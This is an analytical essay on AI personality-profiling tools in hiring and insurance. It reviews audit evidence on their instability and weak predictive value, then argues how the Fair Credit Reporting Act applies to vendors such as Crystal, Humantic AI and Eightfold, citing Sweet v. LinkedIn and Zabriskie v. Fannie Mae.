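Crystal also relied on users' ratings and endorsements of its profiles, but people are poor judges of how accurate their own profiles are. Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people readily accept vague, flattering descriptions of themselves as accurate. Participants in the Gemini study rated their chatbot profiles 4 out of 5 for accuracy, the same as their questionnaire results, even though the two methods correlated at only 0.38 for agreeableness.

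A vendor could withhold its doubtful predictions, but this helps only if its confidence scores track accuracy. Piastra and Catellani tested ChatGPT-4 on what 360info describes as more than 2,400 student essays and the feeds of nearly 300 X users. Matšenas and colleagues report that the model's confidence was a poor guide to whether its trait scores were right. Rhea and colleagues found that Humantic AI showed 100% confidence whenever a résumé contained both an email address and a LinkedIn link, which suggests that the figure measured confidence in having found a profile.

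### Résumés, links and file formats

That audit was mainly meant to test stability. The researchers, who included the computer scientist Julia Stoyanovich and the journalist Hilke Schellmann, bought ordinary subscriptions to Humantic AI and Crystal. Between November 2020 and September 2021, they submitted the résumés, LinkedIn profiles and Twitter accounts of 94 graduate students at New York University. They then changed one thing at a time, such as the file format, and compared the scores.

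Their standard came from a psychometrics textbook by Nunnally and Bernstein, which sets 0.90 as the minimum reliability for decisions about individuals and 0.95 as the desirable level. The table gives the lowest and highest correlations across the traits that each product scored.

| What changed | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 1.00 |
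| LinkedIn link added to the résumé | not tested | 0.08 to 0.69 |
| LinkedIn profile in place of the résumé | 0.23 to 0.53 | −0.31 to 0.30 |
| Same résumé scored a month later | identical | 0.96 to 1.00 |
| LinkedIn profile 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

Both products were consistent when they got exactly the same file again. A vendor could truthfully advertise that. The trouble began with changes that have nothing to do with character. For a few students, Crystal's score for steadiness jumped from about 30 to about 60 when it read a PDF instead of plain text, and for others it fell by half. (Humantic AI had the easier format test, PDF against Word.)

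The choice of source affected scores most. Both vendors let employers rank one candidate's résumé against another's LinkedIn profile as though the scores were interchangeable. For Humantic AI, the figures in the table come from the 27 students whose résumés didn't mention LinkedIn. On some traits, students who scored high from their résumés tended to score low from LinkedIn. The figures are uncertain with so few students, but they are far below 0.90.

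When a résumé contained a LinkedIn link, Humantic AI appeared to ignore the résumé and score the LinkedIn page. It then tied the email address on the résumé to that page and returned the same personality whenever the address came up again. In one case the address belonged to a student's reference rather than the student. A résumé could also affect the score for the LinkedIn profile it linked to, which changed after the researchers submitted a résumé containing the words "sneaky" and "adversarial".

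Time gaps complicate some of these comparisons. The software processed the résumés with and without links about four months apart, and students may have rewritten their LinkedIn profiles over most of a year. Still, adding a summer internship to a profile shouldn't change someone's personality. The sample was also limited to technical students, and Humantic AI noticed the audit after a week, though the researchers had no reason to think it changed anything in response.

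Video software has had similar problems. In 2021 reporters at the Bavarian broadcaster BR tested Retorio's software, which scores personality from application videos. They had an actress deliver the same text several times with changes to her appearance. Wearing glasses or a headscarf changed her scores, as did a bookcase in the background.

Both tests used software from about five years ago. Retorio has since moved into coaching, and Crystal and Humantic AI have had time to fix the problems the auditors found. An employer considering Crystal or Humantic AI today would need a new test. It could run a crude one in an afternoon by submitting the same people's résumés and LinkedIn profiles and comparing the results.

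### Job performance

Even a stable score that matched a questionnaire perfectly would be only as useful as the questionnaire. Personality tests predict job performance only modestly. Rhea and colleagues quote one group of specialists, Morgeson and coauthors, who call the tests' validity for job performance "often disappointingly low". A 2022 review of selection methods by Sackett and colleagues put the correlation between conscientiousness and job performance at about 0.19.

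An inferred score loses most of even that. If it correlates at 0.3 with the questionnaire, and has no connection to performance except through the trait, its correlation with performance is the product of the two:

$$0.3 \times 0.19 \approx 0.06$$

By the earlier formula, about 52% of the people it places in the upper half would perform in the upper half.

The assumption in the middle of that calculation is open to challenge, and challenging it is the vendors' best argument. Sylvara, Wang and colleagues note in *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* that other people's descriptions of someone often predict behavior better than the person's own. Software might also pick up something that a self-report misses. Youyou and coauthors found that predictions from Likes were more accurate than self-ratings for some life outcomes. But the outcomes listed in their abstract include substance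 use, political attitudes and physical health, which most employers have no legitimate reason to predict.

Sylvara and her coauthors offer some direct support. They had a chatbot interview 130 students and 88 working adults about their behavior at work, and used software to score the answers. The scores predicted "organizational citizenship", which means helping colleagues and doing more than the job requires, better than questionnaires did. However, the participants reported that behavior themselves, in a survey during the same study. Someone who tells a chatbot about helping a coworker will probably say the same in the survey. The software also did not distinguish well between the traits, and the conversations were about work, which makes them very different from somebody's old posts.

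The closest thing to a real trial of social media screening used human judges. Van Iddekinge, Lanivich and colleagues (2016), in *Social Media for Selection?*, had 86 recruiters rate the Facebook pages of college students applying for full-time jobs. They later asked supervisors how well the students who had started work were doing. The correlations between the recruiters' ratings and job performance ranged from −0.13 to −0.04, so the ratings were no use for predicting performance. They also tended to favor women and White applicants. Software may read pages more consistently than recruiters, but it could be tested in a similar way. A vendor could score applicants, keep the scores from the employer, and compare them with job performance a year later.

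### Faces and pay

A much larger study, *AI Personality Extraction from Faces* (Guenzel, Kogan and colleagues, 2026), seems at first to show that inferred personality predicts careers. The researchers used software to estimate the Big Five personality traits from 96,000 LinkedIn photographs of MBA graduates. The scores predicted the rank of the graduates' business schools, their pay and their later advancement about as well as race, attractiveness or educational background did.

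Race also predicts pay, but that is no reason to hire by race. Pay and promotion reflect both how people work and how managers treat them. If managers favor confident-looking faces, a score computed from faces will predict salaries even if it is unrelated to performance. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can your face predict your salary* lists several possible links between faces and personality. Genes and hormones may affect both, and the way others perceive someone may reinforce certain traits. None of these links would show whether a higher salary was deserved. The researchers warn that employers' use of such scores raises concerns about statistical discrimination and individual autonomy.

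A personality score inferred from someone's Facebook activity could easily reflect how well off they are, and would then appear accurate in any test against salaries. In *Predicting individual-level income from Facebook profiles*, Matz, Menges and colleagues (2019) predicted the incomes of 2,623 Americans from their Likes and status updates, with a correlation of up to 0.43. That is higher than the correlations usually found when predicting personality.

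### Faked questionnaires and weak interviews

Vendors can fairly reply that the alternatives are also flawed. Applicants inflate their answers on personality questionnaires, and Sylvara and colleagues cite research in which this harmed hiring decisions. *AI Prediction of Labor Outcomes*, a summary of the photograph research, presents the photo score as harder to manipulate than a survey.

Photo scores may be harder to manipulate today because few people know that their pictures are being scored, but that advantage would shrink as the practice spread. People already use LinkedIn profiles to promote themselves, and anyone can ask a chatbot to make one sound more conscientious. The audit suggests that a few words or a different kind of file can be enough to change a score. Applicants who know this can exploit it, and honest applicants may lose out because they submitted the wrong kind of file.

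The claim that interviews predict job performance poorly is true of unstructured interviews but not structured ones. Sackett and colleagues found a correlation with job performance of about 0.19 for unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever comes to mind. That is about the same as for conscientiousness. Structured interviews, which put the same job-related questions to everyone and score the answers against a fixed scale, reached 0.42, the highest of any method they reviewed. By the earlier formula, a correlation of 0.42 puts about 64% of people in the correct half. Structured interviews cost more because they take time and need trained interviewers, which is a real reason to want software. But an employer that replaces a structured interview with a profile based on public posts is probably giving up a good deal of accuracy to save money.

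Interviewers seem to judge personality at least as well as automated video interviews do. In earlier studies cited by Sylvara and colleagues, interviewers' ratings had correlations of 0.18 to 0.45 with applicants' self-reports. For scores from automated video interviews, the correlations were 0.07 to 0.29, lowest for conscientiousness. The applicants and questions differed, so the gap is only suggestive.

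### Insurance claims

Insurers would need different evidence, because a trait that makes someone a good colleague may have little to do with whether they crash a car. None of the studies above compared inferred traits with insurance claims. The health and substance use results from Facebook Likes might interest a life insurer, but an association with volunteers' self-reported health does not show that Likes can predict when policyholders will die.

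Insurers should be able to close this gap more easily than employers. Employers often have only a supervisor's opinion to check a score against, and they never learn how rejected applicants would have done. An auto insurer has years of recorded claims from many thousands of customers. It could score those customers, see whether the ones rated as careless cost more to insure, and check whether the score adds anything to driving record, mileage and age. A driving score trained on claims has at least been through the first of these checks. If a vendor has checked a conscientiousness score only against questionnaires, an insurer that used it to set prices would be relying on an estimate of personality and guessing that it predicts claims.

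## When a profile counts as a consumer report

Under the FCRA, whether a communication is a consumer report depends on what it is about and what people use it for, so a profile can be wrong about Dana and still qualify. The test is one long sentence in 15 U.S.C. § 1681a(d). The table breaks that sentence into parts and applies them to the profile that described Dana as "low conscientiousness, not a team player".

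| What the definition requires | Dana's profile | How clear it is |
|---|---|---|
| A "written, oral, or other" communication | The vendor shows the profile to the freight company | Clear |
| "Any information" | The profile contains predictions, which nobody had recorded before | Probably met, but a vendor can contest it |
| A bearing on one of seven matters | It rates her conscientiousness and teamwork | Clear |
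| Use, expected use or collection as a factor in deciding eligibility | The freight company bought it to choose between applicants | Clear for Dana, often contested elsewhere |
| Personal credit or insurance, employment, or another purpose the Act lists | She applied for a job | Clear |

The communication must also come from a consumer reporting agency, which the Act defines separately. The FTC's 2011 staff guide, *40 Years of Experience with the Fair Credit Reporting Act*, points out that the two definitions depend on each other. We assume for now that Dana's vendor is such an agency.

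### Character and mode of living

Three of the seven matters concern credit: credit worthiness, credit standing and credit capacity. The other four are character, general reputation, personal characteristics and mode of living. "Personal characteristics" is broad enough to cover a product that its vendor calls a report on "work style".

Courts have read these words broadly. *Sweet et al v. Linkedin Corporation* (2015), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, cites several examples, including one appeals court's finding that a list of former employers bears on a person's mode of living and another court's similar finding about past addresses, which can suggest how closely someone is tied to a community or how often they change jobs. A vendor that sent the freight company Dana's three short jobs and her posting times instead of a label would therefore do little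 to keep the profile from counting as a consumer report.

A score can bear on a person's character even if it is only weakly accurate, though a vendor might argue otherwise. The report that called a Pennsylvania woman an alcoholic was about her character, whether or not she drank. The Act also gives people a right to dispute inaccurate reports, which would be pointless if inaccuracy took a report outside the Act.

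### Whether a prediction is information

A prediction is less clearly "information", but it probably qualifies under the Act. A vendor could argue that the word means gathered facts, such as a conviction or a missed payment, and that a personality score is only the vendor's opinion. That argument is difficult to make because the Act uses the phrase "any information" and defines a reporting agency as a business engaged in "assembling or evaluating" information. Evaluating information produces judgments, and it would be odd for Congress to regulate the evaluation but not the result.

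Credit scores are the best precedent. A credit score uses records of past borrowing to predict whether someone will repay. FTC staff wrote in 2011 that a consumer report includes a "numerical or other evaluation of data" by an agency, and they gave the credit score as their example. Dana's personality score is the same kind of evaluation, with different inputs and a different outcome. Lenders can check credit scores against later repayments, while nobody observes conscientiousness directly. The vendor could cite this difference to argue for an exemption, but it only justifies trusting the personality score less.

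FTC staff also say the Act can cover opinions. In their example, a lender that describes a customer's account as "slow pay" is not making a consumer report, as long as it bases that opinion on its own dealings with the customer. The lender would not need that exemption if opinions could never be consumer reports. In *Ernst v. Dish Network*, a 2014 case that the *Sweet* order cites, a federal court in New York held that a report labeling a worker "high risk", a term about as vague as "not a team player", fell within the seven matters.

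*When AI Meets the FCRA* (2026), from the law firm Fox Rothschild, reverses the vendor's argument. It argues that the more a tool goes beyond organizing facts such as job titles and dates to produce subjective assessments and scores, the stronger the case that its output is a consumer report. This is right about scores but overstates the contrast with facts. FTC staff say that plain records of someone's jobs, education and licenses are also consumer reports if a consumer reporting agency supplies them to an employer.

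The CFPB advised enforcers in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2024–06* (2024) that reports scoring a worker's performance or risk level may be consumer reports. The agency rescinded the guidance in 2025, according to Built In. ClearStar's *CFPB Withdraws Several Guidance Documents for FCRA and Consumer Reporting Agencies* reports that the CFPB withdrew 67 guidance documents on a single day that May. Plaintiffs can no longer cite the circular as the agency's current view, but the wording of the statute it interpreted has not changed. A court that excluded personality scores from the definition of a consumer report would still have to explain why credit scores are included.

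### Why the purpose matters so much

Suppose a salesperson looks Dana up to decide whether to send her a chatty email or a brief one. The vendor could supply the same profile, but that sale by itself would not involve a consumer report, because nobody is deciding whether Dana is eligible for anything. Similarly, FTC staff say that a list of someone's old addresses is not a consumer report if the buyer uses it only to locate an uninsured driver.

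A report qualifies as a consumer report if the buyer uses it to decide eligibility, if the agency expects that use, or if the agency collected the information for that use. In *Pappas v. City of Calumet City*, which the *Sweet* order also discusses, a city told a credit bureau that it wanted a report on a man for employment purposes, then used it to investigate his company. The court held that it was still a consumer report because the bureau had expected the city to use it for employment purposes.

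This creates a problem for vendors that offer profiles to both recruiters and salespeople, as Crystal and Humantic AI do. The definition covers information that an agency collects "in whole or in part" for eligibility decisions. FTC staff take this to include reports supplied for both covered and other purposes. In its circular, the CFPB adds that agencies generally may not supply consumer reports for targeted marketing, citing the appeals court decision in *Trans Union v. FTC* (1996). If a vendor keeps one profile of Dana for all its customers, selling to recruiters could therefore restrict what it may sell to marketers. This gives the vendor a strong commercial reason to say that its profiles are not for hiring.

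Some courts have gone further and counted any agency report that *could* be used for a listed purpose as a consumer report. Nearly every personality profile from an agency would then qualify. In *Mende v. Dun & Bradstreet* (1982), the federal appeals court for California and other western states was wary of this reading, repeating the criticism that it would cover almost any collection of information about a person.

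A profile may count as a consumer report even if its seller says it is not for hiring. The data brokers Spokeo and Instant Checkmate both posted disclaimers forbidding customers to use the companies' data for eligibility decisions. The FTC still took action against them, alleging that they had advertised their data for those decisions (FTC, 2016).

In the view of FTC staff, a report does not become a consumer report under the Act because someone uses it in a way the seller neither knew of nor could reasonably anticipate, provided the seller took reasonable steps to prevent that use. The seller might require buyers to certify that they will not use the report for eligibility decisions, audit them, and act against those who break the promise, but a small-print disclaimer on a website falls well short of this.

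Ferretly's warning against using its personality insights to reject candidates looks weak by this standard, since Ferretly markets them for use before hiring. The warning also covers only rejection, while the Act's test is whether a report is a factor in deciding eligibility. An employer that uses a high score to break a tie in someone's favor is using it as a factor. Humantic AI's description of its insights as "only suggestive in nature" does not help much either, since a factor need not be decisive.

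"Employment purposes" covers promotion, reassignment and retention as well as hiring, so a profile of a current employee can count. A profile used for insurance can count only if the policy is mainly for personal, family or household use. FTC staff consider a report used only to check a claim to be outside the definition, because the insurer has already accepted the customer. A federal court in California had decided otherwise in a 1973 case about a disability claim.

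### What the Act leaves out

A communication that fits the definition may still fall under an exclusion. The exclusion most useful to vendors covers a report containing information "solely as to transactions or experiences" between the person and whoever makes the report. If Dana's former manager tells the freight company that she was often late, the manager is describing her former employer's own experience with her, and the Act does not apply. If the manager instead tells a screening company, which passes the information on, the screening company is making a consumer report.

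FTC staff say this exclusion covers drug test results that a laboratory sends directly to an employer, because the laboratory tested the sample itself. A company that gives candidates a personality test could make a similar argument. If courts accepted it, Dana would have less protection under the Act when she knowingly took a test than when a stranger's software profiled her without her permission.

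A vendor that reads public posts might make the same argument using another of the staff's examples. Someone who drives past a person's house and reports what they see is reporting their own experience, and the vendor could say that its software does the same when it reads Dana's LinkedIn page. *Salazar v. Golden State Warriors* (2000), as described in the *Sweet* order, gives this argument some support, because the court applied the exclusion to a private investigator's report that an employee used drugs.

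But Dana has had no dealings with the vendor, and the page mostly records her dealings with other people, including her jobs at other companies and possibly recommendations from coworkers. Because of the word "solely," even a little second-hand information about her takes the report outside the exclusion. It is less clear whether training a model on *other* people's data would have the same effect. The court in *Salazar* held that a list of car owners in the investigator's report did not matter, because it was not about the employee. The CFPB, however, said in its circular that the exclusion does not cover algorithmic scores when the developer draws on data from outside sources.

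Recruitment agencies have a separate exclusion in § 1681a(o), but it applies only to what would otherwise be an "investigative consumer report", meaning one that relies on interviews with neighbors, friends, associates or other people who know the applicant. An agency that phones Dana's old colleagues can use the exclusion if she agrees before it collects any information and again before it passes any to the employer. The agency must also tell her that she can ask for the substance of her file. Software built Dana's profile from posts rather than interviews, so the exclusion seems not to cover it, even if a recruitment agency supplied it.

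Removing her name would probably not help either. FTC staff wrote in 2011 that information that doesn't identify a specific person is not a consumer report, even if it is used in an eligibility decision. But they added that a report without a name can still count if someone could reasonably link it to the person. A profile that reads "Applicant 4417: low conscientiousness" is therefore about Dana if the freight company knows that 4417 is her number.

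The FTC went further in 2016. According to *The FTC report on how big data interacts with the law* (2016), by the law firm Covington, the FTC used a footnote to abandon a position that dated back to 1973. It now said that a report prepared for an eligibility decision about particular people is a consumer report even if the seller has removed their identities. Covington called the footnote puzzling. Under either position, a general finding that people who post after midnight leave freight jobs sooner is not a report on anyone. An employer could buy that finding and itself apply it to Dana.

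### *Sweet v. LinkedIn*

The case closest to Dana's involved Reference Search, a feature LinkedIn sold to subscribers. An employer who searched for an applicant got a list of the applicant's current and former employers, and a list of people in the employer's own network who might have worked at one of those companies at the same time as the applicant. LinkedIn advertised this as a way to "get the real story on any candidate" and did not tell candidates about the searches.

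Tracee Sweet applied for a hospitality job through LinkedIn. By her account, the company told her she would be hired, then changed its mind after checking references she had not supplied. She and three other applicants sued under the FCRA. In April 2015, Magistrate Judge Paul Singh Grewal dismissed their complaint for four reasons, most of which would not help a company that scrapes pages to infer personality.

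Grewal held that the job histories were LinkedIn's own transactions or experiences with its members, since members had supplied them for LinkedIn to publish. This is debatable, because FTC staff say that a bank passing on a loan application is not reporting its own experience. The application describes the customer's dealings with others, just as a job history describes a member's dealings with employers. Grewal answered that people do not fill in loan applications so that banks can share them, whereas sharing is the point of LinkedIn. Even if he was right, his reasoning does not seem to cover the vendor, because Dana gave her history to LinkedIn and not to the vendor, and she never gave anyone a conscientiousness score to publish.

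He also found that LinkedIn was not acting as a reporting agency when it published those histories, because it was doing what its members wanted. He contrasted this with a private suit against Spokeo, where nothing suggested that the plaintiff had volunteered the data. A company that scrapes Dana's page looks more like Spokeo than LinkedIn.

Another reason the list of possible references failed was that it described other people. The applicants argued that a notorious reference, such as Bernard Madoff for someone seeking a job in finance, would reflect on them. Grewal pointed out that the search did not show whether an applicant knew the people listed. Dana's vendor could make a similar argument if its software had guessed her traits mainly from her job title, since the result would describe other people in that job more than it described her. But the vendor presents the result as a description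 of Dana, while LinkedIn did not present its list as a description of the applicant.

Grewal's last reason, the most useful to vendors, was that employers used the search to find people to ask, and any judgment of the applicant came from those people. A workplace telephone directory can serve the same purpose without being a consumer report. This reasoning would help the vendor of a tool that only finds candidates' contact details. It might also cover a profile that an employer uses only to prepare interview questions, but that case is harder. If the freight company questions Dana about deadlines because her profile describes her as careless, the software has already supplied the kind of judgment that Reference Search users had to get from other people.

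The order was an early ruling by one magistrate judge and does not bind other courts. Mintz's *California District Court Holds That LinkedIn's "Reference Searches" Function Is Not a Consumer Report* explains that the court let the plaintiffs amend their complaint, so the order was not final even for them.

The suit against Eightfold AI, now in the same federal district, raises the same question about profiles much more like Dana's. Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026) lists "team player" and "introvert" among the labels Eightfold allegedly gives applicants. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that the Act does not apply to software that analyzes information people provide for employers' internal use. Epstein Becker Green's *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports* suggests the court may also consider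 the exclusion for a firm's own transactions and experiences.

Whether a profile counts as a consumer report may depend largely on where the data came from. Eightfold says that candidates intentionally shared the data or customers provided it, according to the National Law Review. That would put the company closer to LinkedIn's position. Bloomberg Government's *AI Hiring Tools Violate Federal Law* reports that the plaintiffs allege Eightfold scraped data on more than a billion workers. Even if Eightfold's account is accurate, someone who sends an employer a résumé has shared a work history without asking anyone to pass on a judgment of their personality.

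## When the maker of a profile counts as a reporting agency

The profile that rates Dana "low conscientiousness, not a team player" is a consumer report only if a consumer reporting agency supplied it. If a manager at the freight company had read her posts and written the same words, the FCRA would not apply to that assessment. Congress regulated the business of supplying reports, and some companies that now help employers judge applicants say they are not in that business.

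### Fees, regularity and third parties

Under 15 U.S.C. § 1681a(f), a consumer reporting agency is a "person", which can be a company, that works for "monetary fees, dues, or on a cooperative nonprofit basis". It must regularly engage, "in whole or in part", in "assembling or evaluating" information about people, and its purpose in doing so must be to supply consumer reports to third parties. It must also use some means of interstate commerce, as anyone selling over the internet does.

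Dana's vendor easily meets the definition. It charges for profiles and produces them regularly, unlike a former colleague who looked her up once as a favor. Because of the words "in whole or in part", the vendor is covered even if it earns most of its money from sales teams. It collects her LinkedIn page and posts, which is assembling, and scores them, which is evaluating, although either would be enough. The freight company is a third party. Apart from the software, the vendor's business is the same as Retail Credit's in 1969. The CFPB already lists Ferretly and Fama as consumer reporting companies.

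Other vendors have a stronger case that they are not reporting agencies. Few of them send anyone a report the way Retail Credit did. They give the employer a login, and the profile appears on the employer's screen, often inside the system where it keeps its applications. Such a vendor can say that it supplies only a tool and that the employer makes the profile. Nobody thinks a spreadsheet company becomes a reporting agency when a manager uses its program to rank applicants. FTC staff accepted the general point in their 2011 guide, writing that a company that sells software for processing credit reports is not an agency because it is not assembling or evaluating anything.

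The comparison works well for a program that runs on the employer's computers with no further involvement from the vendor, but less well for one that runs on the vendor's servers and applies a model the employer cannot inspect.

### *Zabriskie v. Fannie Mae*

The most useful case for vendors is about mortgages. Fannie Mae buys home loans from lenders and licenses them a program called Desktop Underwriter, which they use to check whether it would buy a particular loan. The lender enters the borrower's details, imports credit reports it has bought from the credit bureaus, and gets back a document called DU Findings, with no Fannie Mae employee involved.

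Richard and Kristin Zabriskie had sold their previous home in a short sale, meaning that the lender agreed to let them sell it for less than they owed. Fannie Mae would buy a new loan two years after a short sale, but only seven years after a foreclosure. When the couple tried to refinance, three of the eight DU Findings about them showed a foreclosure that had never happened. Two lenders turned them down. A jury awarded them $30,000, and the trial court added more than $720,000 in attorney's fees and costs.

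In *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the Ninth Circuit overturned the borrowers' entire win by two votes to one. Judge Clifford Wallace held that a company's "purpose" is its specific intent, meaning what it is trying to do rather than what results. He concluded that Fannie Mae was trying to tell lenders which loans it would buy, not to report on borrowers, even if some lenders would inevitably use DU Findings to judge them. He added that the program gave lenders no information or evaluation of a borrower's creditworthiness beyond what they or the credit bureaus had supplied.

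He cited in support *Kidd v. Thomson Reuters*, decided the same year, in which the federal appeals court in New York held that an agency must intend its information to constitute a consumer report. Thomson Reuters had forbidden subscribers to use its software for credit or employment checks, and had taken measures to stop them. Under a literal reading of *Kidd*, a company could avoid being treated as a reporting agency because it misunderstood the law. A better test is whether the company intends its customers to use the information to decide eligibility, whatever it calls that information.

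Vendors should be careful about which version of *Zabriskie* they cite. According to Justia's *Zabriskie v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), the January 2019 opinion rested partly on a holding that Fannie Mae did not regularly assemble or evaluate information. The amended opinion, issued that October, rests only on purpose and assumes without deciding that Fannie Mae did assemble or evaluate information. The Northern District of California's *Banneck v. Federal National Mortgage Association* (2019), another suit over the same program, relied on the January version. A vendor that cites the January opinion or *Banneck* for the software defense, the idea that only the user of software evaluates people, is relying on a ground that the appeals court has removed.

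Judge Robert Lasnik dissented, and his reasoning seems to apply to modern hiring software as well. DU Findings usually ran to five or six pages and covered the borrower's income, debts, credit history and risk factors. The program could also return "Approve/Ineligible", meaning that a loan was an acceptable risk although Fannie Mae would not buy it. If Fannie Mae had wanted only to announce what it would buy, "eligible" and "ineligible" would have been enough. The program had also produced new information. The credit bureaus had no code for a short sale, and Fannie Mae had programmed the software to treat one ambiguous code as a foreclosure, so the software added a foreclosure that had not been in anyone's data.

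Lasnik also answered the software defense, which the majority had not addressed. The FTC staff's exemption for software sellers dates from a 1997 letter and rests on the assumption that the seller will have no further connection to the information. Fannie Mae, however, ran the program on its own network and agreed in its contracts to obtain credit data as the lender's agent, so lenders were subscribing to a service. Fannie Mae compared its program to a measuring tool, such as a laser, that anyone can use. Lasnik replied that Fannie Mae was taking the measurements itself and selling them.

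The law firm Allen Matkins suggested that later plaintiffs might use the dissent as a model. Towards Justice, a legal group that joined a brief in *Zabriskie*, now represents the two applicants suing Eightfold.

The majority opinion binds federal trial courts in California, including the one hearing the Eightfold case, but it protects hiring vendors less than it may seem to. Fannie Mae was announcing its own decision about its own money. Dana's vendor, by contrast, is not deciding whether to hire her, and a recruiter has little use for a conscientiousness score except to judge the person it describes. The majority also relied on Fannie Mae's charter, which keeps it from dealing directly with borrowers, and on a passage of the FCRA that seems to distinguish Fannie Mae from reporting agencies. No comparable law sets hiring vendors apart. Vendors can fairly rely on the case's demanding test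 of intent and on Wallace's warning that a law's protective aim does not justify stretching its words.

### Vendors that apply the employer's rules

A vendor might also argue that it only carries out instructions, since the employer defines the job and decides what counts as a good candidate. *Juster v. Workday, Inc.*, an August 2022 order from the Northern District of California, shows why this argument may not help. The case concerns Workday as an employer, not the hiring software it sells. Workday had offered Benjamin Juster a job on condition that he pass a background check by HireRight, a screening company, and he sued both companies over the forms they had given him.

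HireRight compared applicants' records with guidelines that Workday had set. One line of its report on Juster read "Does Not Meet Company Standards". HireRight accepted that it was a reporting agency rather than a mere tool, because the duties that Juster accused it of breaching belong to employers. Judge Edward Chen agreed, citing an earlier decision that describes an agency as "a provider of information for the use of others". He dismissed the FCRA claims but allowed Juster to refile them.

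Chen also discussed two cases in which a vendor's scoring might itself be the adverse action. In *Goode v. LexisNexis* (2012), the vendor kept a database of people with a history of theft or fraud and checked member employers' applicants against it. It graded some applicants "noncompetitive" and sent them rejection letters on the employers' letterhead. The applicants alleged that no employer reviewed the grades. The court held that the vendor could owe them the warning that normally comes from an employer. Under *Mix v. Asurion* (2016), too, the answer depends on how much reviewing the employer does. Chen doubted that Juster could make such a claim, because HireRight's contract left every rejection to Workday.

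HireVue, like many vendors, stresses that employers make the final decision. A contract that says this makes it harder to treat the vendor as the one who rejected Dana. But it also presents the vendor as a company that supplies information for someone else to act on, which is close to Chen's description of an agency.

Fannie Mae tried to avoid this by calling itself a "joint user", a term from a CFPB manual for companies that decide on a customer's application together and so may share reports about them. A court in Pennsylvania had accepted that argument in 2004 from Freddie Mac, which also buys mortgages. Lasnik rejected it because Fannie Mae's part ended when it delivered its findings, and the lender alone made the decision. Most companies that sell scores to employers likewise deliver the scores and leave the decision to the employer.

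### The Match Score

*Kistler v. Eightfold AI Inc* may settle part of this question for hiring. Erin Kistler, who has about 19 years of experience in product and project management, applied to PayPal, and Sruti Bhaumik, who has more than ten in project management, applied to Microsoft. Both applied through web addresses belonging to Eightfold. Bhaumik says she received an automated rejection two days after applying for a post in "responsible AI". Neither knows what score she got. They sued in a California state court on January 20, 2026, and the case then moved to federal court (No. 3:26-cv-1768, according to Akin Gump).

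The suit centers on Eightfold's Match Score, which ranks the candidates for a job from 0 to 5 in increments of 0.5. The plaintiffs base their account of how it works on a blog post in which an Eightfold engineer describes three steps.

A language model first turns the candidate's profile and the job description into vectors and compares them. In the engineer's example, this comparison can show that a machine learning engineer at a financial technology company and a data scientist at an insurer may have similar abilities. The software then calculates features that a person could name, including the overlap between the candidate's skills and the job's, the progression of their titles, the similarity between their past employers and the hiring company, and their resemblance to "ideal candidates" and the hiring manager. According to the plaintiffs, it also predicts the candidate's future job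 titles and how likely they are to join a company like the one hiring. Finally, a model combines the features into a prediction, using weights learned from tens of millions of past pairings of candidates and jobs.

Eightfold calls the result a ranking by "likelihood of success". But it advertises training on outcomes that include who got interviews, offers and jobs, so success may partly mean resembling the candidates recruiters have picked before.

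It helps to separate what goes into the score:

$$\text{Match Score} = f_\theta(a, j, o)$$

Here $a$ is what the applicant submitted, and $j$ is the employer's description of the job, including any model employees. $o$ is anything Eightfold has found out about the applicant elsewhere, and $\theta$ is the set of weights learned from other people's careers. Eightfold's public argument is mostly about $o$. It says that it works with what candidates and employers provide, and so has assembled nothing.

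The definition, however, covers "assembling *or* evaluating". Suppose that $o$ is empty and the score rests on Dana's own résumé. Somebody has still judged the résumé by weights that the freight company did not choose and cannot see. If Eightfold did the judging, it does not obviously matter where the résumé came from. In a 2024 circular, since rescinded, the CFPB suggested a different test, under which a developer assembles or evaluates if it generates scores with data from anyone other than the employer receiving them, including the developer's other customers. Using $\theta$ might be enough to meet that test.

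Eightfold's best reply is that this would cover too much. An ordinary applicant database that sorts people by years of experience also "evaluates" them, and it would be strange if its maker owed every applicant a copy of their file. One possible distinction is who chose the criteria. An employer that sorts by years of experience chose that criterion itself, whereas the judgment is the vendor's if its software learned from data on millions of other people that three short jobs are a bad sign. No court has adopted this distinction in a hiring case, though, and Eightfold can point out that employers adjust its score for each job.

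### What Eightfold admits and denies

The plaintiffs' allegations vary a good deal in how well they support them.

| Allegation | What it rests on | Eightfold's position |
|---|---|---|
| The score ranks candidates from 0 to 5 | Eightfold's website and blog | Its own published description |
| The model learned from tens of millions of past candidate–job pairs | The engineer's blog post | Its own published description |
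| Eightfold builds profiles with data from LinkedIn, GitHub and Stack Overflow | The plaintiffs' reading of its privacy policy | Denies compiling dossiers from third-party sources |
| Eightfold infers applicants' attitudes, intelligence and abilities | A quotation from its privacy policy | Its own wording, but the policy's link to the Match Score is only alleged |
| Eightfold gathered the two women's social media profiles, location data and device activity | "Information and belief" | Denies scraping social media |

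Lawyers use the phrase "information and belief" for something a client thinks is true but does not know first-hand. The claims about social media and location would make the case most like Dana's, but they are also the weakest. Fisher Phillips' *Job Applicants Sue AI Screening Company for FCRA Violations* (2026) reports that Eightfold says it does not scrape social media "and the like".

The privacy policy looks more damaging. Its list of the personal data Eightfold collects includes inferences used to create a profile of someone's "preferences, characteristics, predispositions, behavior, attitudes, intelligence, abilities, and aptitudes". These terms are close to "character" and "personal characteristics" in the FCRA. But the wording is nearly identical to a passage in California's consumer privacy law, which lists such inferences as one type of personal information, and companies often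 copy the law's categories into their policies to be safe. The sentence shows that Eightfold reserved the right to hold such inferences, but it is poor evidence that the Match Score includes a measure of anyone's attitudes.

Eightfold's marketing is harder to explain away, because the company has advertised the profiles of more than a billion people and called its platform the "world's largest, self-refreshing source of talent data". In its April 2026 motion to dismiss, according to MLex, it called itself an AI company with software that employers build into their own HR systems. MLex's *Eightfold AI files reply in support of dismissing US privacy case* (2026) reports that in July the company denied selling reports and argued that the FCRA is a lasting solution, "just to a different problem".

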